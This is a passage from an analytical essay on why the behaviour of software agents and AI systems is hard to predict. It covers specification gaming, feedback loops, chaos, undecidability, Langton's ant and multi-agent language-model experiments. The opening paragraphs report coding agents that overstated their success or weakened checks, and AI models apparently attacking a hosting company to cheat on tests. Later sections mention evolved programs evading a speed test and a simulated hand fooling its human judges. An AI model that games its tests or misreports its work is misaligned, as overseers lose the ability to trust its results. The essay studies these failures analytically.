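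The contradiction may come largely from differences between the tasks. A strong model can often do a SpecBench task properly, so it has less use for a shortcut, but it can pass an impossible task only by taking one. *EvilGenie* (2025), by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, is consistent with this explanation. Gaming rates generally fell as models solved more of its problems, but the researchers could not rule out that the gaming had only moved to harder tasks. Thaman likewise found that some models that behaved well on standard tasks took shortcuts on harder versions.

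Rogero reports that Transluce, another research group, also found such behaviour in transcripts of ordinary use, where coding agents overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. The most serious case in his review was in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set.

Developers can by now expect a model to look for shortcuts, but the particular shortcut and its reach can still surprise them. This resembles the "unsurprising surprise" of Ronald and Sipper's litter robot, except that their engineer knew the limits of what the robot might do. Nobody has measured comparable limits for these models, whose rates of shortcut-taking vary between 0% and 80% from one test to another.

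### Are these just bugs?

Some of these cases are ordinary programming errors that can be found and fixed. Cheney's simulator let robots sink into the floor, and once the researchers corrected it, evolution produced inchworm-like crawling and a horse-like gallop.

A bug can't be exploited until someone or something finds it. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert, and it found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and the score kept rising. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best score by a program from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not heard of the bug despite decades of play. A search tries many odd moves that people playing sensibly would not, and keeps any that raise the score.

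Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world because the underlying fault is a false assumption, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For example, someone who sets a program to improve traffic flow may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a physical chip, without a simulator, to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The winning circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it performed worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to the rest. It depended on subtle electromagnetic effects that a human engineer would not have thought of using.

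The boat's case is different again, because every part of the game worked as written. The researchers wrongly believed that earning points would go along with racing. This could be called a bug in the score, and fixing it means writing down what one actually wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that a simplified score is hard to make safe. If the agent may choose its actions partly by chance, there is always some pair of behaviours that the simplified score and the true aim rank in opposite order, unless one of them gives every behaviour the same value or they rank all behaviours identically.

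A small example shows why chance matters. Suppose an agent has three possible behaviours:

| Behaviour | Stand-in score | True value |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

The stand-in can mislead even though C is first and A is last in both columns. An agent that chooses C 40% of the time and A otherwise has an average score of 0.8 and an average true value of 1.2, which places it below B on the stand-in but above B on the true aim.

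The proof shows only that such disagreements exist, not that training will find them or that they will do much harm. In this example, a search that could reach C would settle there, with a good result. The paper also shows that safe stand-ins exist if the agent has only a limited set of behaviours.

People can judge behaviour directly instead of writing a score, and OpenAI thought that even a little of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Such feedback helps, but people can be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that human judges were training to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it appeared to be holding the object.

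A score learned from examples can go wrong too. OpenAI used one to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned goblins or similar creatures happened to score higher. According to Rogero, OpenAI then used those answers to train new models, which created a feedback loop and spread the habit to several versions.

A designer may need several attempts to close a loophole, even after seeing exactly what is wrong. Charles Ofria, working with Avida, wanted to stop its programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent, yet copying speeds still rose. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so many passed the test. He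 succeeded by measuring how fast programs copied themselves in the main population, where slowing down would have left them with fewer descendants.

The remaining surprises were sound solutions, not bugs. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. Such a gait would be useful to a robot that had lost the use of its feet. AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol was also a sound solution, a legal move that astonished experts and helped to win the game.

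Box surfing is harder to classify. Baker and colleagues present it as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated tool use, but later list it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Krakovna and colleagues say that there is no objective way to separate good novel solutions from bad ones, and here the answer seems to depend on the purpose of the game. Box surfing was a success as a demonstration that competition leads to new strategies, but it would be useless as practice for real robots, because a robot standing on a box cannot move the box by pushing on itself.

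## Why can behaviour not be read off from the rules?

The hide-and-seek game's programmers wrote the rule that made box surfing possible, but the behaviour still surprised them. In most of the cases so far, somebody knew the rules or could have read them, yet did not foresee the resulting behaviour. Such failures of prediction can have at least five separate causes, and a remedy for one often has no effect on the others.

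### An ant on a beach

An agent's rules only fix how it responds to its surroundings, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing the surroundings too. Herbert Simon illustrates this in *The Psychology of Thinking* with an ant walking home across a beach. The ant has only a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there: it climbs a steep ridge at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Someone who saw only a sketch of the path might guess that it was made by a skier, or by a boat sailing upwind between islands. Simon proposed that the ant is quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of its behaviour is "largely a reflection of the complexity of the environment".

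He meant this as a hypothesis to test by giving a model ant a few simple abilities and checking whether they account for the path. He mentioned Grey Walter's tortoise as an existing machine of this sort.

Designers can't solve the problem by checking every possible beach, because there are too many. Even if the ant's rules fit on a card, a grid of just 100 squares, each either clear or blocked, allows 2¹⁰⁰ different beaches, or about 10³⁰.

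Simon's ant would presumably walk straight home on a perfectly smooth beach, but other agents make their own obstacles. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins extends the parable to a community of ants watched over weeks and months. If the ants leave trails, later ants walk on a beach that earlier ones have changed. The puck-gathering robots changed their arena in the same way, so a map of it would have been out of date within minutes.

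A good survey of the surroundings removes this cause of surprise if the agent doesn't change them. If it does, the designer has to either test the agent in the real place for about as long as the job will last or simplify the surroundings, for instance by giving a delivery robot a level floor and keeping everything else off it.

### Loop gain

An agent's surroundings include other programs, which can send the agent's output back to it. We can test whether such a feedback loop is dangerous by giving it a small push and measuring the size of the push when it returns. The ratio of the returning push to the original is the loop gain, *g*. After *n* rounds, a push of size *e* becomes *g*ⁿ*e*.

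After 20 rounds, a gain of 0.9 shrinks the push to 12% of its original size, while a gain of 1.1 makes it 6.7 times as large. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker howls because the gain is above 1. The two booksellers had a gain of about 1.27.

Gains just below 1 can also cause trouble. If the push repeats every round, its effects add up to *e*/(1 − *g*), which is twice the push at a gain of 0.5 and a hundred times the push at 0.99. A loop that seemed harmless in testing may therefore produce much larger effects after a small change to one program.

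The gain can also be negative, so that the push comes back in the opposite direction. Suppose a heating program corrects any error in a room's temperature by 120%. If the room is 1° too cold, the program makes it 0.2° too warm, then 0.04° too cold, and the error soon disappears. If two copies run in the same room and neither is designed to account for the other, together they correct the error by 240%. A room that is 1° too cold then becomes 1.4° too warm, then nearly 2° too cold, and the swings keep growing. Either program would pass a test on its own, and nobody could find the gain of −1.4 by reading one program, because it arises only when both run together.

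Loop gain measures only quantities that can grow or shrink. Mathbot and FrescoBot kept switching a page between the same two versions without anything growing. Detecting a loop like this requires checking for states that recur.

Someone who can read both programs can calculate the gain in advance. Otherwise, they may still be able to measure it by disturbing the system slightly. Designers can then reduce the gain by making each correction smaller. If each heating program corrects only 60% of the error, the pair behaves like the single program that worked. Designers can also tie the output to something outside the loop, such as what a book cost to buy.

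### Two forecasts that part

Sensitive dependence can arise even in a single program with a very short rule. A standard example is the logistic map, which biologists use as a simple model of a population. Let *x* be the population as a share of the largest possible one. The next value is *rx*(1 − *x*), where *r* controls the rate of growth. With *r* = 4 and a start of 0.3, the next value is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. The table shows the values that result from this start and from another that differs by one millionth.

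| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.17695 | 0.15051 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.10610 | 0.00209 | 0.104 |
| 19 | 0.37936 | 0.00835 | 0.371 |
| 20 | 0.94178 | 0.03313 | 0.909 |

For the first 15 steps, either run can be used to predict the other fairly well. By step 18, one population is fifty times as large as the other, and by step 20, one is near its maximum while the other has nearly died out.

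Each step multiplies a small gap by about 4 × |1 − 2*x*|. This factor is the loop gain on the error, and it averages about 2 over a long run, so the gap roughly doubles each step. Twenty doublings turn a millionth into about one. The population can't grow without limit as the book price did, because *x* stays between 0 and 1. At *r* = 2, errors shrink instead, and every start between 0 and 1 leads to 0.5.

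Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten steps, and a forecast 100 steps ahead requires knowing the start to about thirty decimal places. It is usually better to keep measuring as the system runs and restart the forecast each time. It is also easier to predict how often the population will be in a given range than its value at a particular step. From almost any start, it spends a third of its time below 0.25, even though a rough measurement of the start is not enough to predict its value at step 1,000.

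At *r* = 4, the calculation is easy because a formula gives step *n* directly: if *x*₀ = sin²θ, then *x*ₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ). Prediction is still hard because the formula doesn't help a forecaster who lacks the digits of *x*₀.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Sometimes people know the starting state exactly but still can't calculate what will happen. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker's answer is "stops", the program runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

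In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. For example, no checker can determine for every bot whether it will ever delete a website's front page. Given any program, one can build a bot that runs that program in isolation and deletes the page once it finishes. The bot deletes the page only if the program stops, so a perfect checker for deletions would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not for questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

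### Langton's ant

The simulated ant that passed Ronald and colleagues' emergence test is Langton's ant, which Chris Langton devised in the 1980s. It shows how hard it can be to predict what even two rules will do. The ant stands on an endless grid of white squares.

1. On a white square, it turns right, paints the square black and moves forward one square.
2. On a black square, it turns left, paints the square white and moves forward one square.

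The ant turns right at each of its first four steps, which takes it round a block of four squares and leaves them all black. Its starting square is now black, so it turns left and paints the square white. It makes another small circuit and returns to the same square at step 8. For a few hundred steps the pattern stays fairly symmetrical. Then it becomes a disordered blot, and the ant's path over it has no visible regularity.

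According to *Dynamics of Langton's ant allowed to periodically go straight* (2018), the disorder ends at step 9,977. The ant then builds its highway by repeating a sequence of 104 steps, which moves it two squares along a diagonal each time.

Mathematicians have proved that the ant never stays within a limited area, whatever pattern it starts on. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, in *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, call this the main result about its movement. The ant turns at every step, so it alternates between horizontal and vertical moves, and it always enters a given square by the same kind of move. If it stayed in a limited area, it would eventually visit only squares that it kept returning to for ever. It would enter the rightmost square in the top row of these either always from the left or always from below. Because it repaints the square on each visit, it would turn left and right there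 alternately. Every second visit would therefore take it up or to the right, out of this group of squares, which is a contradiction.

Gajardo and colleagues also showed that the ant can compute. They designed patterns that act as logic gates, in which the colour of an input square determines whether the ant crosses an output square and changes it. Combining these gates lets the ant evaluate any logic circuit, so a general shortcut for predicting the ant would also be a shortcut for evaluating every such circuit. If the starting pattern may be infinite, the ant can simulate any computer, and some questions about its behaviour are undecidable, like the halting problem.

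Nobody has proved that the ant always ends up on a highway when it starts with a finite number of black squares. Every such start that people have tried leads to one, but *Sideways on the highways* (Lutfalla, 2025) reports little progress towards a proof or a counterexample. With a proof, one could answer any question about a finite start by running the ant until it reached the highway and working out the rest with simple arithmetic.

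Lutfalla describes a related ant with six colours that can build a diagonal highway, build a horizontal one or trace an ever-growing rectangle, depending on its finite starting pattern. In *Ants on the highway* (2024), Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao prove that another six-colour ant has infinitely many different highways. Small changes to the rules can also greatly delay the appearance of a highway. An ant in the 2018 study that goes straight ahead on every 41st step wanders for 280,085,922 steps before it reaches one, so someone who stopped the simulation after 100 million steps could wrongly conclude that it never does.

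As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out what follows the disorder is to run the ant. In principle, running it also removes the surprise, but nobody can know beforehand how long the run must be.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram (2002), in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than the process itself takes. This is close to Bedau's weak emergence, which also depends on there being no shortcut. Wolfram contrasts irreducibility with chaos theory, in which prediction depends on knowing the starting conditions completely. Predicting an irreducible process takes a lot of work even with that knowledge.

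The definition is reasonable, but Wolfram also claims that practically all behaviour which isn't obviously simple is irreducible. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) calls this a conjecture and describes the usual definition as lacking robustness. It is hard to say how much less work would count as a shortcut, partly because different kinds of computer do the same job at different speeds. Langton's ant shows another difficulty, since its first 10,000 steps may be irreducible but anyone can work out where it will be after a million.

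In a recent essay, *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram applies the idea to software errors. He examines small Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write digits on a tape. One seems to add 1 to any number. It works for every input from 0 to 6 but turns 7 into 9. A slightly larger machine is right up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Wolfram thinks irreducibility is the ultimate source of such surprises.

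His first machine is poor evidence for that. It fails on exactly the numbers that are one less than a multiple of 8. Wolfram explains that the binary form of these numbers ends in 111, which makes the machine write wrong digits on its way back along the tape. A failure that follows such a simple rule is reducible. The example does show that a run of correct answers can come just before a wrong one.

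Wolfram also argues that if people could foresee everything a program will do, they would have no reason to run it. But a shopkeeper can know exactly how a till works and still want it to add up the bill. People usually want to foresee something limited, such as that the till will never get a sum wrong. Wolfram accepts that even irreducible systems have "pockets" of predictable behaviour, and he proves that some of his adding machines are always right.

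Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such pockets systematically. They studied rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules of this kind. For each rule, they replaced blocks of cells with single cells and looked for a new rule that would correctly predict the blocks. They succeeded for 240.

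One of these, rule 146, produces seemingly random patterns. But its cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a block counting as 1 only when all three cells are 1. The blocks then follow a very simple rule, in which a block stays at 1 only if both of its neighbours are also at 1. Runs of blocks at 1 therefore shrink steadily from both ends, even though the individual cells look disordered.

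The result is weaker for irreducible systems, where it matters most. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the predictable feature they found in it is trivial, namely that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start. So irreducible systems can have predictable features, but these are not guaranteed to be useful. Ronald and Sipper's engineer did have a useful one, because the client cared only about the share of litter the robot collected, and tests had already established that share.

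### From every program to one bot

The halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out a single checker that can always correctly predict the behaviour of every program, with no limit on how long the programs may run. It is still possible to be sure what some programs will do. For example, a bot that goes once through a list of 500 pages, and spends at most a minute on each, will finish within 500 minutes. Questions with a time limit can also be answered in principle. To find out whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input, one can run it for a million steps.

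Checkers are also possible if they don't have to decide every case. In *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011), the tools must always be correct but can answer "unknown". *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by the same researchers, describes a tool that can handle more than 20,000 lines of code and reports trying it on device drivers, the programs that let a computer work with its hardware.

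Designers have a further advantage, because they choose which program to write. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to show that no test can establish for every AI system whether its outputs are acceptable. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and making sure that the whole always stops. In one of their designs, a filter checks each output and replaces unacceptable ones with a harmless default. The problem returns when such a system runs in a loop, as an agent, because checking single outputs doesn't show that the loop will end or that a series of outputs is acceptable. They suggest a counter that forces the loop to end. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining what the filter should accept.

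Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that no algorithm can certify that a general AI system will stay safe as it rewrites itself. Yet he grants that one fixed system can be verified at one moment, and his result about rewriting has the same form as Rice's theorem, in that it rules out a method that works for every self-changing system. A developer has only one system to deal with, and could forbid any rewrite that removes the filter. Gumbau Mezquita fairly regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but his theorem doesn't show how much usefulness would be lost.

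### What a proof leaves out

A better objection to relying on proofs is that a proof covers only the surroundings its author described. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying programs that run across several computers, explicitly assumes that its model includes everything the real operating system, network and attackers might do. Proofs can't remove some of these assumptions, such as those about attackers. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) advises attackers to look for a false assumption when they want to break a system whose security proof is correct.

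Bugs found in verified software support this. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, and it comes with a proof that its translations are faithful. The problems described in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) were all in the specification or the unproved parts, mostly in the final stage that writes out the instructions. Even so, CompCert had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) also found mistakes in the specifications of verified code from Amazon's cloud business, and one report led to a large audit of related code.

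*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) checked a payment program against a model of the outside world. On one point, the model, the program and an emulator of the payment equipment all matched each other but not the real equipment. Only a test in the production sandbox revealed the fault.

A proof therefore shows less when the surroundings are open, but it is still useful. If the proof is sound, any remaining surprise must come from a false assumption, so testers can check the assumptions one by one. Some proofs need hardly any assumptions about the surroundings. A bot that counts its edits and never makes the same edit to a page more than three times can't get stuck in a loop like Mathbot's, whatever other bots do, although whether the page ends up correct still depends on them.

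### Small faults that combine

Someone who writes a proof has to state the assumptions. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) reports that engineers of ordinary software rarely document theirs fully, and often don't know enough about every component to do so. Each unstated assumption may be true nearly all the time, and may do little damage when it alone fails.

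The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) how such failures can add up to a disaster. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In a system with complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack for stopping them. Nuclear power stations, one of Perrow's examples, have both features. A university also has many complex interactions, but problems there can usually wait a few days.

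Testing misses these combinations because each one is rare, even when there are many of them. Suppose a system has 100 parts, and each is slightly faulty 1% of the time, independently of the rest. Any particular pair is faulty together only once in 10,000 checks on average, so testers are unlikely to see what that pair does. But there are 4,950 pairs, and at any moment there is about a 26% chance that at least two parts are faulty. Most pairs will be harmless together, but Perrow worried about the few that aren't, especially when the trouble spreads before anybody understands it. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, because each device is another part that can interact with the others.

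Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that are complicated and tightly coupled yet have very few catastrophes, including air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and some nuclear power operations. They credited habits such as constant training, backup for critical tasks, close attention to minor errors, and letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision.

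Perrow and the Berkeley group disagree less than they seem to. Perrow argued that the risk of accidents can't be reduced to zero, while the Berkeley group argued that good organisation can make it low. Neither claim is easy to test. Perrow called accidents inevitable without saying how often they would happen, so a long run without one can't refute him, and the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records. Trained people can also prevent an accident only if they have time to act, and software can move too fast for them. On 6 May 2010, fast traders bought and resold 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. Good habits help at such speeds mainly if the system also has pauses that give people time to act.

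Programmers can deal with part of this cause by writing their assumptions down and having the program check them as it runs. Slack, in the form of a delay, a spending limit or fewer connections between the parts, deals with the rest, but it is useful only if somebody is watching. The booksellers' programs changed their prices only once a day, which left plenty of time to step in, and the price still reached $23 million.

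### A case for each cause

Most of the cases already described have more than one cause, but each of these shows one of them especially clearly.

| Cause | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The puck-gathering robots | A plate in the arena ended up on top of the heap |
| Feedback | The two booksellers | Each price was a multiple of the other, and the gain was above 1 |
| Sensitive dependence | Braitenberg's "frightened" vehicle, heading straight for a lamp | The slightest turn decided which way it would swerve |
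| Limits of calculation | The R pentomino | Nobody knows how to find out when it settles without running it |
| Unstated assumptions and tight coupling | Knight Capital | Old code, a reused setting and one missed server cost over $460 million in about 45 minutes |

Unlike the other examples, the R pentomino is a pattern on a grid, not an agent with a task. The failures of the Wikipedia bots and trading programs did not depend on an undecidable question. The halting problem therefore rarely explains why a particular bot misbehaved, and in the best documented cases somebody with access to all the rules could have found the fault in an afternoon.

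## Does adding more agents make a system less predictable?

Most of the documented cases involved only two programs, such as two booksellers' programs or two Wikipedia bots. Systems with many more programs might seem even less predictable. Yasseri made a strong version of this claim in his 2017 essay, where he wrote that unpredictability "increases exponentially" with the number of individuals.

The essay gives no measure of unpredictability and no data in which the number of agents varies. Its two main examples are Wikipedia, which has many simple bots, and arguments between chatbots, which need only a few sophisticated programs. Unexpected conflicts arose in both, which weakens the claim because it suggests that surprises don't need large numbers of agents. Yasseri's own team had taken the more balanced exchanges in smaller Wikipedia editions as a hint that conflict is more likely where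 there are fewer bots. In a third example, Yasseri worries that a self-driving car trained in Germany might not cope with the unwritten rules that Italian-trained cars follow. The worry is reasonable, but it is about how different the agents are, and two cars at one crossing would be enough to cause the problem.

### Counting what could happen

The number of pairs of agents that might interfere with each other is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten times as many agents make roughly a hundred times as many pairs. The number of joint states grows much faster, because it is exponential. If each agent is either busy or idle, every extra agent doubles the number of joint states, just as every extra square doubled the number of possible beaches for Simon's ant.

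However, the number of possible states doesn't measure uncertainty about the outcome of interest. Tossing more coins, for example, makes the exact sequence harder to guess but the share of heads easier to guess. Nobody can predict which of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences a hundred coins will produce, but the share of heads will be between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. With only ten coins, the chance of landing in that range is 66%, and with a thousand it is almost 100%.

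Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the answer. The full sequence of 100 coin tosses takes 100 bits, while the number of heads takes about 4.4. Even for the full sequence, uncertainty grows only in proportion to the number of tosses, although the number of possible sequences grows exponentially.

Coins don't respond to each other, of course, and agents may. Any serious case for Yasseri's claim has to come from interaction.

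### May's condition

In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May published *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, which challenged the common belief that ecosystems with more species are steadier. He considered *n* species close to a balance point. Each would return to balance at the same rate if left alone, and May set that rate to 1. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, called the connectance. The effects are random numbers, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size *s*. For large *n*, May concluded, the system is almost certainly stable if

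*s*√(*nC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

Roughly, this happens because about *nC* other species act on each species, some pushing its population up and others pushing it down. These effects partly cancel, so their combined size grows only as the square root of their number. When that combined effect exceeds the species' own tendency to return to balance, small disturbances can grow. This is the loop gain described in the previous section, applied to a whole network.

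Suppose *s* is 0.2 and each agent affects a quarter of the others. Ten agents give a value of 0.32, which is well within the stable range. A hundred give 1, the limit of stability, and four hundred give 2, which is unstable. If agents resemble May's species, an operator could therefore add many of them without trouble before the system became unstable.

But this result depends on each newcomer affecting a fixed share of the existing agents, and many systems don't grow like that. If each agent interacts with about 16 others, whether the system has a hundred agents or a million, *nC* stays at 16 and the value stays at 0.8.

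Stability also depends on how the links are arranged. May cited computer experiments by Gardner and Ashby in which systems of 12 species with 15% connectance were almost never stable. When the 12 species formed three separate blocks of four, with 45% connectance inside each block, the system was stable about 35% of the time. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012), Allesina and Tang calculated how the limit changes when the effects come in matched pairs. If one side of each pair gains what the other loses, as with predators and prey, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75, which allows more than seven times as many species. If pairs either compete or help each other, it falls to about 0.61.

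Agents that all push the same way are worse, because their effects don't cancel out. If every agent nudges every other by 0.02, the limit is 2,500 agents when the signs are random and 51 when they are all positive. Traders who sell because others are selling are closer to the all-positive case.

These results concern stability, which is not quite the same as predictability. An unstable system moves away from its balance point, but its path may still be easy to forecast. The two booksellers' prices were unstable for weeks, yet Eisen reproduced them closely with two multiplications.

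### Players who keep adjusting to each other

May's calculation shows when a system will leave its balance point but not what it will do next. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied what happens next for two players who repeatedly play a game with many possible actions. The researchers set the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. Each player keeps a score for every action, adding what the action earned or would have earned and letting old scores fade. Players choose high-scoring actions more often.

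The outcome depended mainly on how quickly old scores faded and how far one player's gain was the other's loss. Players with short memories settled into a single stable pattern. Those with long memories and similar interests settled into one of many patterns. When players had long memories and opposed interests, they often never settled, and their behaviour cycled or became chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting state led to large differences later.

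Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended this to more players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. They calculated that the range of settings in which learning converges to a stable pattern shrinks towards nothing as the number of players goes to infinity. They suggest that chaos and similar behaviour are the norm in complicated games with many players.

This result comes closer to supporting Yasseri's claim than May's condition does, because chaos limits prediction. It still doesn't show that unpredictability grows exponentially, and it depends on strong assumptions. Each player has a very large number of actions. The players learn from averages over many rounds, so chance in individual rounds doesn't affect the result. Most importantly, every combination of the players' actions gives each player a separate random payoff. Ten players with ten actions each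 would need 100 billion payoffs, and a change in any one player's action would give all the others new, unrelated payoffs.

Few real situations resemble random games. A driver's delay depends mostly on how many people are using the same road, and hardly at all on who they are. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that games of this kind always have a settled pattern, and drivers who switch one at a time to a quicker road will eventually reach one. So many real games with many players are not chaotic, although a typical random one may be.

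The order in which players move can also reverse the result. In *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2023) studied players who switch to whatever is best against the others' current choices. In large games, players who take turns in a fixed order almost never settle. With the same number of players and the same payoffs, picking the next player at random lets them settle in almost every game that has a stable outcome.

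### Averages, and copies of one model

An operator with a hundred agents often cares about their average, such as the mean time to answer a customer. If the agents vary independently, the average of *n* agents has 1/√*n* of the spread of a single agent, so the average of a hundred agents has a tenth of that spread. This is the best reason to expect larger systems to be more predictable.

It fails when the agents tend to err together. If any two have a correlation of *r*, the spread of the average is

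√((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*)

times the spread of one agent. The table compares independent agents with agents whose correlation is a modest 0.2.

| Number of agents | Spread if independent | Spread if correlation is 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The last column never falls below √0.2, or about 0.447. Averaging over a hundred correlated agents reduces the spread about as much as averaging over five independent ones, and adding nine hundred more barely reduces it further. The average doesn't become less predictable as agents join, but the total does. If an operator has to pay for everything the agents spend, the bill for a hundred independent agents has ten times the spread of the bill for one, and the bill for a hundred correlated agents has about 46 times the spread.

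Copies of one language model are likely to make correlated errors because they share the same weights and training data, and usually much the same instructions. One can think of each copy's error on a task as the sum of a shared part, which comes from the model, and a private part, which comes from the random choice of words and whatever that copy happened to read. The correlation between copies' errors is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. A misleading sentence on a web page will tend to mislead every copy that reads it, and adding copies averages away only the private part.

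Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

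Correlation also affects how many agents fail at once. Suppose each of 100 agents fails on 1% of days. If they fail independently, at least one fails on 63% of days, but ten or more fail together on fewer than one day in ten million. If they are copies that fail on exactly the same inputs, all 100 fail on 1% of days and none fail on the rest. An operator who watched the copies for a month would probably see no failures and think them more predictable than the independent agents.

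### Groups of language models

Calculations like these can't establish how real agents behave when they talk to each other, and researchers have begun to test this. The simplest experiments study conventions, such as which of several names a group uses for something. Baronchelli (2026) notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that he and his colleagues published a paper with the same title in 2006, long before they could use language models.

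In the earlier work, simple programs met in random pairs. One sent the other a word for an object, inventing one if it had none. If the receiver already had the word, both deleted all their other words for the object. If not, the receiver added it to its list. No program had access to the whole group, yet the group always ended up with a single word. Larger groups took longer, and the number of exchanges per program grew roughly as the square root of the group's size.

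Anyone who knows the rules can be confident that such a group will agree on a word, but can't predict which one, because the rules treat all words alike. Adding agents doesn't make agreement harder to predict, and the winning word is a matter of chance in a group of any size.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeated the exercise with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Two agents at a time chose a name from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each had a memory of only its own recent rounds. The groups reached a shared name, as the simple programs had, but some names won more often than they would by chance, even where single agents had shown no preference at the start. Someone who had watched several groups could therefore predict the winning name better than by chance, but someone who had tested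 only one agent could miss the bias.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Everyone else switched to that name only when these committed agents exceeded a certain share of the group. That threshold varied greatly with the model and the strength of the existing convention. Near the threshold, one or two agents can decide the result, so a forecast that works well elsewhere can fail badly there.

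In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues varied the size of groups playing this kind of game. The effect of size did not rise or fall steadily, and it differed between models. But above a critical size, the simulations converged to what a deterministic calculation predicted from the group's starting state. Small groups strayed from that prediction because a few chance choices early on could change the outcome. This is the clearest result from language models on Yasseri's claim, and it goes against the claim, though only for a game in which agents choose from a short list of names and do nothing else.

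Agents do less well on harder tasks. *AgentsNet* (2025), by Grötschla and colleagues, tested networks of up to 100 agents on problems such as choosing a leader or reaching agreement when each agent could talk only to its neighbours. Strong models did well in small networks and worse as the networks grew. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), by Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, asked agents to settle on a single number that none of them had any reason to prefer. They often failed even without saboteurs, and larger groups failed more often. They usually failed by stalling rather than by agreeing on something wrong.

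A higher failure rate can make a system more or less predictable. If a group's success rate falls from 95% to 50%, its next result becomes harder to predict. If the rate falls further, to 5%, the result becomes easy to predict again, because the group will almost always fail. A study that reports only error rates at different group sizes can show that larger groups are worse at a task without showing that they are less predictable.

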